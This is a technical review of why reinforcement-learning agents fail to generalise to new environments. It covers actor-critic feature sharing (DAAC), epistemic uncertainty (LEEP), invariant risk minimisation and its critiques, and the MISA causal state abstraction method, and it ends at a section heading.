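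In agents that learn from images, the actor and the critic usually share most of their network. Training the critic builds features that identify levels, and because of this sharing, the actor receives those features too. An unfamiliar background in a new level can then change the actor's behaviour even though the right action has not changed.

Giving the actor and critic separate networks does not work well alone, because the actor's training signal is too sparse and noisy for it to learn good features from images. Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, uses separate networks but also trains the actor's network to predict the advantage of an action, the extra return it brings compared with the agent's usual behaviour. Two starting positions with different values can have the same advantages. IDAAC also penalises the actor's features for revealing which of two observations came earlier in an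 episode, since that order is closely tied to the number of steps left.

On a scale where PPO scores 100, DAAC scored 131 on the training levels and 162 on unseen ones, and IDAAC scored 132 and 164. The strongest competing method scored higher on the training levels (145) but lower on unseen ones (152). DAAC and IDAAC also outperformed PPO on cart-pole tasks with video backgrounds.

DAAC changes several things at once, so the most informative tests, run on four games, undid one change at a time. In one variant, the actor's network predicted values instead of advantages, but the critic stayed separate. Another variant predicted advantages but used a single shared network, so the critic's errors still shaped the actor's features. Both did worse than DAAC on unseen levels, which supports the claim that learning to predict values harms the actor's features. However, Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge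 that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

They also trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with less accurate critics tended to generalise better. This is weaker evidence, because adding levels makes values harder to memorise and also improves generalisation for other reasons. Critic error and generalisation would therefore rise together even if the critic's features did no harm.

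After PPO trains on 200 levels of Ninja, its predicted value rises almost linearly within an episode as the agent approaches the goal, which suggests that the critic has learned to predict how many steps remain. This linear trend disappears after training on 10,000 levels. DAAC's critic still shows the trend after 200 levels, but this does not affect the actor because DAAC uses separate networks for the actor and critic.

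Lyle finds another reason for critics to memorise, which lies in the way they learn. A critic that corrects each prediction towards the next one does not remove all its errors at the same speed. In the simplest case, where the critic stores a separate value for every state, its error is a sum of patterns across the states. After training time t, the size of pattern i is

exp(−t(1 − γλᵢ)) × (its initial size),

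where λᵢ is close to 1 for a smooth pattern, which barely changes from one state to the next, and can be as low as −1 for one that flips sign at every step. With γ = 0.99, the extreme rates are 0.01 and 1.99, so the most jagged errors shrink about 200 times as fast as the smoothest. Learning from complete returns would shrink both at the same rate.

Early in training, the critic therefore fits sharp differences in value between neighbouring states, before it has learned how values vary more broadly. Lyle argues that this makes the network tend to treat each state separately later on. To measure this, Lyle updated a network on one state, recorded how its outputs changed on others, and repeated this for many states. If most updates barely change the outputs on other states, the network behaves more like a lookup table.

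In Procgen agents trained on 10 levels, updates to DAAC's separate critic were more local early in training than those to any other network tested. In several games, updates were much less local in actors that received no gradients from the critic. Lyle measured this only on training levels, so the results show a tendency to memorise but not how much it reduces performance on new levels.

If early training damages the network, distilling the finished agent into a newly initialised network might avoid the problem. The new network learns to copy the agent's outputs, so it never has to fit the critic's early predictions. Lyle found that distillation made the outputs smoother and more robust to small changes in the input, but brought no significant improvement on new tasks that differed substantially from the training environment.

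### Uncertainty about which environment the agent is in

An agent can also fail in a new environment when it can observe all the information it needs. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right place. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training makes it rely on maps. If it misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, it would do better in new zoos by looking through windows.

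The map shows where the otters are, but the robot has seen too few maps to be sure how to read a new one, so the otters' location is partly hidden from it. An agent in this position should act cautiously, gather information or change course after a mistake. Training never teaches it to do so, because it is no longer uncertain about the environments it trains in.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this with a game in which the agent must name the type of garment in a photograph. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses a point and tries again with the same image. A standard agent trained with DQN, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest predicted return, always gave the same answer to the same image, so if its first guess on a new image was wrong, it kept repeating that guess.

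The experimenters compared the agent with two modified versions. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other worked through the remaining labels in order of confidence. All three had the same training performance, but the unmodified agent did worst on new images.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten labels, the first guess is right on 80 per cent of new images, and an episode stops after 20 guesses. The agent that repeats its first guess loses 20 points on every image it initially gets wrong, so its average return is −4. The agent that eliminates wrong labels makes at most nine wrong guesses per image, so its average return is no worse than −1.8.

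The general theory treats a new episode as a draw from all the environments that are consistent with what the agent saw in training. Write M for an environment, D for the training evidence and J_M(π) for the return of policy π in M. If the agent's initial assumptions about the likely environments are correct, then

expected test return of π = E[J_M(π) | D],

the average over the environments that D leaves possible, weighted by their probability. The agent does not know which M it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, which is a Markov decision process whose state is partly hidden, in this case by the agent's own lack of knowledge. The best policy for it may differ from the best policy for every single environment it contains, just as looking through windows is never the best choice in a zoo with a familiar map. Their algorithm, LEEP, approximates this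 problem with a group of policies, and it improved test scores on several Procgen games.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Adding levels should help whichever explanation is right. With more levels, background colour is less reliably correlated with success, a critic has more level lengths to memorise, and an agent has less to be uncertain about. The curves from CoinRun and Procgen are therefore consistent with all three explanations. Experiments that keep the training levels fixed and change something else are more useful for distinguishing them.

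The critic's role overlaps with the spurious-feature account, because the background that the critic memorises is a spurious feature. The critic's influence also explains why the actor is exposed to a feature it has no use for. The tests on DAAC show that removing this influence makes a difference, so the actor does not pick up such features entirely through its own training. But the failure can also occur without a critic, since the behaviour-cloned cart-pole policies had none and still relied on spurious inputs.

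The guessing game is the clearest case of a failure without a spurious feature. The new images come from the same source as the training images, and the garment in the picture determines the label. The unmodified agent and its variants make the same first guess, so better features cannot explain why the variants score higher. The agents differ only in what they do after a mistake. In the cart-pole experiment, by contrast, ignoring the two added inputs would have closed the gap without any need to gather information or hedge.

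It is harder to say why random actions help in CoinRun. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the noise may help by making the training environments partly unpredictable, so that the agent learns behaviour suited to uncertainty. But random actions also disrupt memorised routes and weaken the link between a timer and the agent's progress, so the spurious-feature account would predict a benefit too.

The distinction affects which remedies can work. A method that finds relationships common to all training environments could teach an agent to ignore a scoreboard or a background colour, but it would not stop the clothing agent from repeating a wrong guess, because the relationship between image and label is already the same in every environment.

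## Coloured digits: invariant risk minimisation in supervised learning

Two methods from supervised learning search for relationships that hold in every training environment. Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP), published by Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen in 2016, applies statistical tests to sets of input variables. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the tests with a training objective so that the idea could work with neural networks. Both methods require each training example to be labelled with its environment, information that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) ignores.

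### Testing sets of variables

ICP fits a separate linear model to predict the target from each subset of the input variables, and tests whether each model's errors have the same distribution in every environment. It then returns the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

In the running example, the subset containing only x passes, because its errors have variance 0.091 in both training environments. The copy z fails, because its best pooled weight, 0.6, gives errors of variance 0.16 in the first environment and 0.04 in the second. Using x and z together also fails, with error variances of 0.065 and 0.035. The empty subset passes, because s has variance 1 in both environments. The two passing subsets have no variable in common, so ICP returns no variables. This is correct about causes, because both readings are effects of s, but it doesn't help someone who wants to predict s.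 For prediction, x, the larger of the two passing subsets, is the better choice.

ICP is also impractical for images. The number of subsets doubles with each extra variable, so even a 14 × 14 image with a red and a green channel, which contains 392 numbers, has about 10¹¹⁸ subsets. In addition, individual pixels rarely cause anything. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causal relations hold between the objects in a picture, so a method for images must learn its own variables.

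### One predictor that is optimal everywhere

IRM divides a predictor into two parts. The representation Φ turns the input into features, and a second function w turns those features into a prediction. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ for applying Φ and then w. IRM solves

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other function w̄ gives a lower Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ).

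The first line is ERM with equal weight on each environment. The second requires the same w to be the best choice for each environment on its own, given the features in Φ. With squared error, this means that the average target for a given value of the features must be the same in every environment. A representation that discards all information about the input can also meet this requirement, so IRM needs the first line to keep the predictor useful.

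An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how IRM differs from ICP. A variable X₁ causes the target Y, and Y causes X₂. X₁ and the noise in Y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting Y from both variables gives weights of about 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂ in the first environment, but 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both. ICP rejects X₁ because the errors are larger in the second environment. IRM accepts it because the extra noise in Y does not change the best prediction.

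### The gradient penalty

The objective is hard to optimise because it contains one optimisation problem inside another. Every candidate Φ has its own best w in each environment, and a training program would have to find these again after each small change to Φ.

Arjovsky and colleagues show that the shortcut of penalising the distance between the shared w and the best w for each environment fails even in their small example. Suppose Φ outputs X₁ and cX₂, where c scales the spurious variable X₂. As c approaches zero, the best w in each environment multiplies cX₂ by an ever larger number to compensate. The penalty therefore grows without limit as c approaches zero, even though c = 0 is the solution.

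They measure the slope of the loss instead. If w is already the best choice in an environment, a small change to w does not reduce the loss there, so the slope is zero. They also fix w at the number 1 and let Φ output the prediction itself. This loses nothing for linear w, because doubling w and halving Φ leaves the predictor unchanged. The resulting method is called IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ].

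Here w is a fixed number that multiplies every prediction. The derivative is the rate at which the loss in environment e would change if all the predictions were scaled up slightly. The coefficient λ weights the penalty. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM, and with a very large λ, the penalty acts almost as a strict constraint.

For squared error the derivative is zero when

E[(Φ(X) − Y) · Φ(X)] = 0,

where X is the input, Y is the target and E is the average over environment e. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, use this form of the condition, which makes small problems solvable by hand.

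### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues turned MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, into a test with a known spurious feature, colour. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so that a digit's shape predicts the label 75 per cent of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80 per cent of the time in the first training environment and 90 per cent in the second, but only 10 per cent in the test environment.

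Colour is the better cue in both training environments, so ERM uses it. Under IRM, the same level of confidence has to be right in both environments, and no level is right for a predictor that uses only colour, which should be 80 per cent confident in the first environment and 90 per cent confident in the second. A predictor that uses only shape should be 75 per cent confident in every environment.

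Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), report these accuracies:

| Method | Training (%) | Test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

A classifier that always followed the colour would score 85 per cent in training and 10 per cent in the test, and ERM's results are close to that. IRM scores about 17 points lower than ERM in training but about 50 points higher in the test environment, which brings it within about six points of a network that cannot see colour.

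The comparison favours IRM, though. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original experimenters trained IRM networks with many random settings and kept the one with the highest worst-case accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues compared the whole range of random settings, using squared error, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But selecting the network with the best training objective would have given a notably worse test result than outputting zero for every image.

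### The running example under IRM

For the linear predictor ax + bz, write c = a + bk. The penalty's condition in an environment with factor k becomes

c² + 0.1a² = c.

This must hold for c₁ = a + b in the first environment and c₂ = a + 2b in the second, so both are roots of the same quadratic equation. If c₁ and c₂ are equal, then b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1/1.1. If they differ, they must add up to 1, which gives two more solutions. Four linear predictors therefore satisfy the condition.

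| Predictor | Error at k = 1 | Error at k = 2 | Training average | Error at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909x | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1.32x − 0.55z | 0.226 | 0.774 | 0.5 | 1.92 |
| −0.80x + 0.86z | 0.932 | 0.068 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

IRM selects 0.909x, which has the lowest training error of the four. The pooled ERM solution, 0.5x + 0.3z, has a lower error but violates the condition, because scaling its output up by 20 per cent would reduce the error in the first environment and scaling it down by 11 per cent would reduce the error in the second. In IRMv1, a moderate penalty is enough to produce most of this effect. At λ = 10, the weight on the copy, z, falls from 0.3 to about 0.02.

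IRM uses the environment labels to divide up the data but does not have to give them to the predictor, whereas the cart-pole agent did receive one. A predictor that receives an identifier of 1 or 2 can divide z by it and recover s exactly, as before. The penalty's condition then holds, because Φ(X) − Y is zero for every example. No predictor can have a lower value of the IRMv1 objective, so IRM selects this one over 0.909x however large λ is. The full two-level objective does not exclude it either, since an output of 0.7, for example, means that s is 0.7 in both environments.

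The other rules for the gain that fit the training data perfectly also satisfy the condition, so IRM does not single out the one that works at k = 3.

The same problem arises whenever a predictor can fit its training data perfectly. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that ERM is already a sensible principle then, although it may need data from many environments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) extends the point to predictors that fit almost perfectly. If the training losses add up to at most δ, the squared slope in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how fast the slope changes with w. A predictor that infers the environment by comparing x with z would have a small training error, and hence a small penalty, even without an identifier. This matters when applying IRM to an agent's critic, because a large network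 may fit the training environments closely by recognising each one.

### How many environments are enough

In the linear running example, two environments were enough to exclude a single spurious input. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed what happens with several spurious inputs. In their model, the label is +1 or −1. Some features have a fixed relation to the label, while another dₑ "environmental" features have a relation to it that varies between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so there is no sampling error.

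When the observation is a linear mixture of the features and Φ is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than dₑ training environments, except in degenerate cases. With dₑ or fewer environments that differ enough from one another, some predictor that uses environmental features also meets the constraint. IRM selects that predictor because it has a lower training error than the invariant one.

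For example, two equally noisy environmental features might have average values for a positive label of 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. Each feature alone is more informative in one environment than in the other, but their sum averages 3 in both, so IRM would accept the sum as invariant. A third environment with averages of 2 and 2 would show that it isn't, because the sum there averages 4. Photographs may contain a great many environmental features, and hardly any dataset has that many environments.

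Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a related result for linear predictors. It requires roughly d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that Φ keeps. One of their experiments had ten causal and ten spurious inputs. The formula gives 12 environments for keeping the ten causal inputs, but they trained on three, and IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or ICP. They regard the formula as pessimistic and report that two environments are often enough in practice.

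The result for nonlinear representations is more damaging. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a Φ that outputs only the invariant features when an example resembles the training environments, and all the features when it does not. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as dₑ grows, because almost no training example falls in the second group. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every example falls in that group, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental correlations are also reversed strongly enough there, its error rate exceeds 97 per cent, apart from a small correction.

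This proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on the IRMv1 objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise them. In Coloured MNIST, by contrast, red and green versions of every digit appear in both training environments.

There are also positive results for the two-level objective. Kamath and colleagues consider inputs with finitely many possible values and environments that vary smoothly, in a precise sense, with some underlying parameter. Almost any two distinct environments are then enough to identify every relationship that is invariant across the whole family. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that a solution of the two-level problem has the lowest possible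 worst-case loss over all environments, without assuming linear relationships or Gaussian data.

It does require the training data to cover all values of the invariant inputs, the representation to have enough dimensions to hold them, and the relation between those inputs and the target to be continuous. The most demanding condition is that every relationship that is stable across the training environments is also stable across all the others. Rosenfeld and colleagues' examples violate this condition, so the two sets of results are compatible. The running example with an identifier also violates it, because dividing z by the label works in both training environments but fails in any environment where the label and the factor differ. Toyota and Fukumizu leave open how to check this condition in their general setting, and their proof does not cover IRMv1.

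### When the penalty admits the wrong predictor

IRMv1 can fail even where the two-level objective succeeds. Kamath and colleagues reduced Coloured MNIST to two binary inputs, one for shape and one for colour. In the original setting, a strict version of the IRMv1 penalty selects the predictor that uses only shape. They then made shape the better cue, so that it agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in every environment, while colour agrees 80 and 75 per cent of the time in the two training environments and 10 per cent of the time in the test environment. The table gives the losses, which are half the mean squared error.

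| Method | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 75% | Test, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Two-level IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a strict penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always output 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and increasing λ makes this worse. Adding training environments doesn't help if colour agrees with the label more than 72 per cent of the time in each of them.

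The failure comes from restricting w to a number. The two-level objective tests whether any function of Φ's output would improve the predictions in one environment, while IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling them all would. A predictor that is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others can pass the IRMv1 test because the two errors can cancel. Among predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically, four satisfy the IRMv1 condition in this problem, and two of them depend on colour. Four linear predictors also satisfied it in the running example, but the right one had the lowest training error there, whereas a wrong one has the lowest here.

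Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding images and found that IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately, a setup closer to the two-input problem.

Yoshida and Slavakis propose a penalty that squares the slope for each example before averaging, so that slopes of opposite sign can no longer cancel. It then gives extra weight to the environment where this average is largest and can give negative weight to the others, which imitates environments more extreme than those in the data. They took the weighting from risk extrapolation, a method that penalises unequal losses. In their tests on synthetic data and four image datasets, the new penalty consistently gave better accuracy and better-calibrated confidence than other versions of IRM.

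The repair would not solve the running example with an identifier. Dividing z by the identifier gives no error on any example, so every slope is zero and no reweighting of the environments can produce a penalty. If s and the noise are Gaussian, 0.909x, which had no penalty under IRMv1, now has one of about 0.33 in each environment, so the repair favours the shortcut more than IRMv1 did.

### Tuning without the test environment

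The best-known practical objection to IRM is that ERM does as well when researchers tune both with equal care. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets and nine training methods. They trained 45,900 networks and compared three ways of choosing settings such as λ. The table gives average accuracy in unseen environments.

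| Data for choosing settings | Coloured MNIST: ERM | Coloured MNIST: IRM | All seven: ERM | All seven: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare examples from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| A training environment left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

ERM's accuracy on Coloured MNIST is well above 17.1 per cent here because DomainBed tests on each of the three environments in turn and averages the results.

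No method beat ERM's overall average by more than one point under any of the three rules. With settings chosen on held-out training examples, ERM also outperformed the best earlier published results on four standard datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect the reasons were a larger network, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning. Later figures from the project, reproduced in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), show little change, with ERM averaging 70.9 per cent on six of the datasets and IRM 70.6. Coloured MNIST in DomainBed is still used as a research problem, and *FML-bench* (2026) gives AI research agents the task of improving on ERM there.

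On Coloured MNIST, IRM leads by almost 12 points when the experimenters can tune it on the test environment, but the lead disappears when they tune on held-out training examples. Colour is a good cue in those examples, so a network that uses it scores better than one that does not. Tuning therefore favours networks that rely on colour, which IRM's penalty is meant to discourage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

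The other six datasets are weaker evidence against IRM. They mostly vary the style of the images, for instance from photographs in training to cartoons in testing, and a picture of a dog has the same correct label in every style. Krueger and colleagues point out that when only the mix of inputs changes, the full input already has an invariant relation to the label. IRM then has nothing to exclude, so there is no reason to expect it to beat ERM. Coloured MNIST is the only dataset in the suite designed to change the relation between image and label.

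Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRMv1 on text where this relation does change. They created misleading cues in book reviews, news articles and film plots, using three methods for each. One method was to insert a word that matched the label 70 per cent of the time in the first training environment, 90 per cent in the second and never in the test. The other two produced the correlation through a hidden common cause or through biased selection of examples.

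IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM in the test environment in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On book reviews with inserted words, accuracy rose from 11.7 per cent with ERM to 67.2 per cent with IRMv1. On new examples from the training environments, IRMv1 was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM. When the cue was equally reliable in both training environments, IRMv1 had no difference to detect and behaved like ERM. Even a small difference was often enough for it to start discarding the cue, and larger differences tended to help more.

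IRMv1 also worked on a correlation that the experimenters had not inserted. They trained classifiers to identify which of two professions a person had from a short biography. The person's gender was the usual one for their profession in 99 per cent of biographies in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other. When the correlation was reversed in the test, ERM averaged 43 per cent accuracy over ten pairs of professions and IRMv1 averaged 79 per cent.

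The benefit was much smaller when the misleading cue was a film actor's name in a review. A moderate penalty (λ = 10) raised test accuracy from 73.9 to 74.5 per cent. A stronger penalty (λ = 100) made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but reduced accuracy to 70.4 per cent.

These results contradict the claim that IRM has no practical advantage, at least for a single cue whose reliability differs between two known environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theory is most favourable to IRM in that case. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, and in several of the tests they flipped a fifth or a quarter of the labels at random. A linear layer cannot memorise tens of thousands of noisy labels, so it could not escape the penalty by fitting the training data perfectly. A network whose layers are all trained could do so far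 more easily, and they leave that case to future work.

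## Learning which state variables matter: invariant prediction in cart-pole and Cheetah

ICP and IRM look for inputs whose relation to a fixed target, such as a digit's label, is the same in every environment. An agent has no such target. The reward at one step doesn't reliably indicate the best action, which depends on how the state will develop afterwards, and the agent's own policy affects which states it reaches. In the paper that reported the cart-pole failure, Zhang and colleagues also proposed a method that takes this into account, called model-irrelevance state abstraction (MISA). It tries to find a description of the state that predicts both rewards and later states in every environment.

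### Hidden states and what an agent can ignore

MISA assumes that the environments form a family of block MDPs. A block MDP has hidden states s, actions a, and three rules. The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state, R gives the reward, and an emission function q produces the observation o that the agent receives. Only the emission function differs between the environments of a family. In environment e, the observation is

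o = qₑ(η, s),

where η stands for everything in the observation that is irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of a wall.

The word "block" refers to the condition that two different hidden states never produce the same observation, either within one environment or across two. The observations then divide into blocks, one for each hidden state, and a single observation is enough to recover the state. A still image of a moving robot breaks this condition because it does not show the robot's speed.

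The condition alone does not make generalisation possible. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem could be arbitrarily hard if no two environments shared any observations. They focus on families whose observations overlap in a structured way, such as those where each observation is the hidden state with extra numbers appended. They also allow η to change over time by rules that differ between environments, and to depend on the state, as a shadow follows a robot, but η must never affect the hidden state or the reward.

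A state abstraction is a function φ that gives the same output for observations between which the agent does not need to distinguish. For a robot that washes dishes, Zhang and colleagues suggest, φ could keep the position and dirtiness of each dish and ignore the wallpaper. A model-irrelevance abstraction meets two conditions. Whenever φ(o₁) = φ(o₂), then for every action a,

R(o₁, a) = R(o₂, a), and

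P(φ(o′) = c | o₁, a) = P(φ(o′) = c | o₂, a) for every abstract state c,

where o′ is the next observation. In other words, observations with the same abstract state must earn the same reward and lead to the same abstract states with the same probabilities. The function that maps each observation to its hidden state meets both conditions in every environment of the family. Lyle points out that a policy that uses only this function's output, and is optimal in training, is also optimal in any new environment of the family.

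### Why the reward's direct causes are not enough

Suppose the observation is a list of variables, and a causal graph shows which variables at one step affect which variables at the next. Keeping only the variables that directly determine the reward may not be enough. In cart-pole, these are the cart's position and the pole's angle.

Suppose the cart is in the same place and the pole leans 5 degrees to the right in two situations, but the pole is swinging back towards upright in one and falling in the other. The current reward is the same in both, and an abstraction that keeps only position and angle would treat them as one. But the next angles will differ, which violates the second condition, and the agent needs to push differently in each. The abstraction must therefore also include the pole's angular velocity, which affects the next angle, and the cart's velocity, which affects the next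 position. In general, it needs all the causal ancestors of the reward, meaning the reward's direct causes, their causes, and so on.

Zhang and colleagues' main theorem is that if S is the set of causal ancestors of the reward, then keeping only the variables in S gives a model-irrelevance abstraction for every environment in the family. The proof relies on S containing every variable that affects its members, since any such variable is also an ancestor of the reward. The next values of the variables in S therefore depend only on their current values and the action. This dependence is the same in every environment because the environments differ only through interventions on variables outside S.

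The theorem also assumes that variables at the same step do not influence each other and have no hidden common cause. Lyle's example of a violation is a system in which two variables both take their value from the same coin flip at every step. An agent can still predict such a system from its current state.

### When the training environments reveal the ancestors

An agent does not know the causal graph, so it has to infer the ancestors from data. Zhang and colleagues show that this is possible when the dynamics and reward are linear and the training environments are varied enough. They take their standard for variety from the conditions that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proved for ICP in the 2015 preprint of *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, and apply it to each ancestor in turn. Lyle summarises this standard as requiring an intervention on each variable in the graph in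 at least one environment, or a particular kind of intervention on all the variables at once.

A variable that never changes in training shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the cart has a warning lamp that stays off in every training environment. An abstraction that includes the lamp along with the true ancestors satisfies both conditions on all the training data, because the lamp never separates two observations. In Lyle's version of the counterexample, the variable takes its old value or a new one with equal probability in a test environment. The probability of moving to any given abstract state with the lamp off is then half what it was in training, so the abstraction's dynamics differ between environments. A neural network may also respond arbitrarily to the lit lamp, because training didn't constrain its response.

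This requirement partly conflicts with the definition of a block MDP family. ICP's conditions require interventions on the causal variables as well as the spurious ones. But a lasting intervention on a causal variable, such as locking a robot's joint at a fixed angle, changes the dynamics that the environments are supposed to share. Changing only the starting state avoids this problem, but the variable then has the chosen value for just one step per episode.

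Lyle resolves the tension by allowing interventions on causal variables in training but not in testing. One could instead intervene on every spurious variable and change ICP to return the largest set of variables that passes its test, rather than the variables common to all passing sets. This change would also help in the running example, where ICP returned no variables. The modified rule would return x, the noisy true reading.

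The number of environments needed depends on how many variables could mislead the agent. Zhang and colleagues assume that each environment changes a single variable, so intervening on ten spurious variables requires at least ten environments. Lyle's argument that two or three environments can be enough is therefore most plausible when there are few spurious variables.

### Searching backwards from the reward

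Linear MISA works backwards from the reward to find its ancestors. It uses a replay pool in which every step is labelled with its environment. The algorithm first runs ICP with the reward as the target and adds the variables it finds to the set S. Each of these variables then becomes a target, and ICP looks for the variables at one step that determine the target's value at the next. The search ends when there are no new targets. In a linear version of cart-pole, the first run would find the position and angle, and later runs would add the two velocities.

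(Taken literally, the pseudocode in both the paper and the thesis would stop after the first run, because it skips any target that is already in S. The accompanying text describes the full search.)

The algorithm inherits ICP's statistical guarantee and its exponential running time, although the seven inputs of the cart-pole experiment would give only 128 subsets for each target. Because the algorithm combines several runs, each run needs a stricter error limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at the overall limit divided by the number of variables. With seven inputs, keeping the overall chance of a mistake at 5 per cent requires a limit of about 0.7 per cent for each run.

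The three-variable experiment, in which ordinary linear predictors failed once the spurious variable took extreme values, was a test of linear MISA. The variables develop as follows:

x₁′ = x₁ + ε₁

x₂′ = x₂ + ε₂

x₃′ = x₂ + ε₃

Each ε is random noise, and the reward is a linear function of x₁ and x₂. The variable x₃ is a noisy record of the previous value of x₂ and affects nothing. The algorithm trained on three environments with different noise distributions.

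ICP can reject x₃ as a substitute for x₂ because the noise differs between environments. Suppose the reward has no noise of its own. A model that predicts the reward from x₁ and x₂ then makes no errors in any environment. If the model uses x₃ in place of x₂, its errors depend on the sizes of ε₂ and ε₃, which vary between environments, so it fails the test. The set of all three variables also passes, with a weight of zero on x₃, but ICP drops x₃ because the smaller passing set does not contain it.

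Linear MISA correctly selected x₁ and x₂, and a linear predictor trained on that pair had no generalisation error, whatever value the experimenters gave x₃.

### Learning the variables with neural networks

When the observations are images, a method has to construct the useful variables from the pixels. The nonlinear version of MISA does this with two encoders. One is shared by all environments and should extract the causal state, while the other differs between environments and should extract everything else.

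| Part | What it computes | Same in all environments? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder φ | The causal representation φ(o) | Yes |
| Encoder ψₑ | A second representation for the remaining information | No |
| Dynamics model f | The next causal representation, from φ(o) and the action | Yes |
| Dynamics model gₑ | The next value of the second representation | No |
| Decoder D | The next observation, from both predictions | Yes |
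| Reward model r | The reward, from φ before and after the action | Yes |
| Classifier C | The probability of each environment, given φ(o) | Yes |

The loss has three terms:

J = J_D + α_R J_R − α_C H(C(φ(o))).

J_D measures how well the model predicts the next observation o′, and J_R how well it predicts the reward:

J_D = Σₑ E[(D(f(φ(o), a), gₑ(ψₑ(o), a)) − o′)²]

J_R = Σₑ E[(r(φ(o), a, φ(o′)) − reward)²].

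H is the entropy of the classifier's output, which measures how uncertain the classifier is. With two environments, H reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the classifier gives each a probability of one half. The coefficients α_R and α_C set the relative weights of the terms.

The agent acts in each environment and stores the steps from each separately. Training alternates between updating the environment-specific parts to reduce J_D and updating the shared encoder and models to reduce J. The classifier and encoder train adversarially, with the classifier learning to recognise the environment from φ(o) and the encoder learning to remove the information that makes this possible.

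Each term compensates for a weakness in the others. If φ output a constant, the classifier would do no better than chance, but φ would be useless for predicting rewards. Keeping the whole image in φ would allow good predictions but also let the classifier identify the environment. The second encoder lets the decoder draw the background without any help from φ.

Even so, the loss does not require φ to contain all the ancestors of the reward. In cart-pole, the reward model needs only the position and angle, and the environment-specific encoder could encode the velocities and everything else the decoder needs. When MISA trains an agent, the actor and critic share the encoder φ, and the critic needs the velocities to predict returns, so training the critic probably makes φ include them.

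Zhang and colleagues also bound the damage that an imperfect representation can do. If Q is the true value of an action under some policy and Q̄ is its value in the learned model, then

|Q − Q̄| ≤ (J_R^∞ + γ L J_D^∞) / (1 − γ).

Here J_R^∞ and J_D^∞ are the largest errors of the reward and dynamics models over all observations and actions, and L limits how quickly values change with the representation. If γ = 0.99 and both J_R^∞ and L J_D^∞ are 0.01, the two values can differ by up to about 2, compared with a highest discounted return of 100.

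They argue that such errors shrink as the total number of samples grows, even if the number of environments stays the same. But the bound depends on the largest error over all observations, including those from new environments, and more samples from two training environments do not measure that error. The argument works only if φ has already removed whatever differs in the new environment.

### Results on Cheetah and cart-pole

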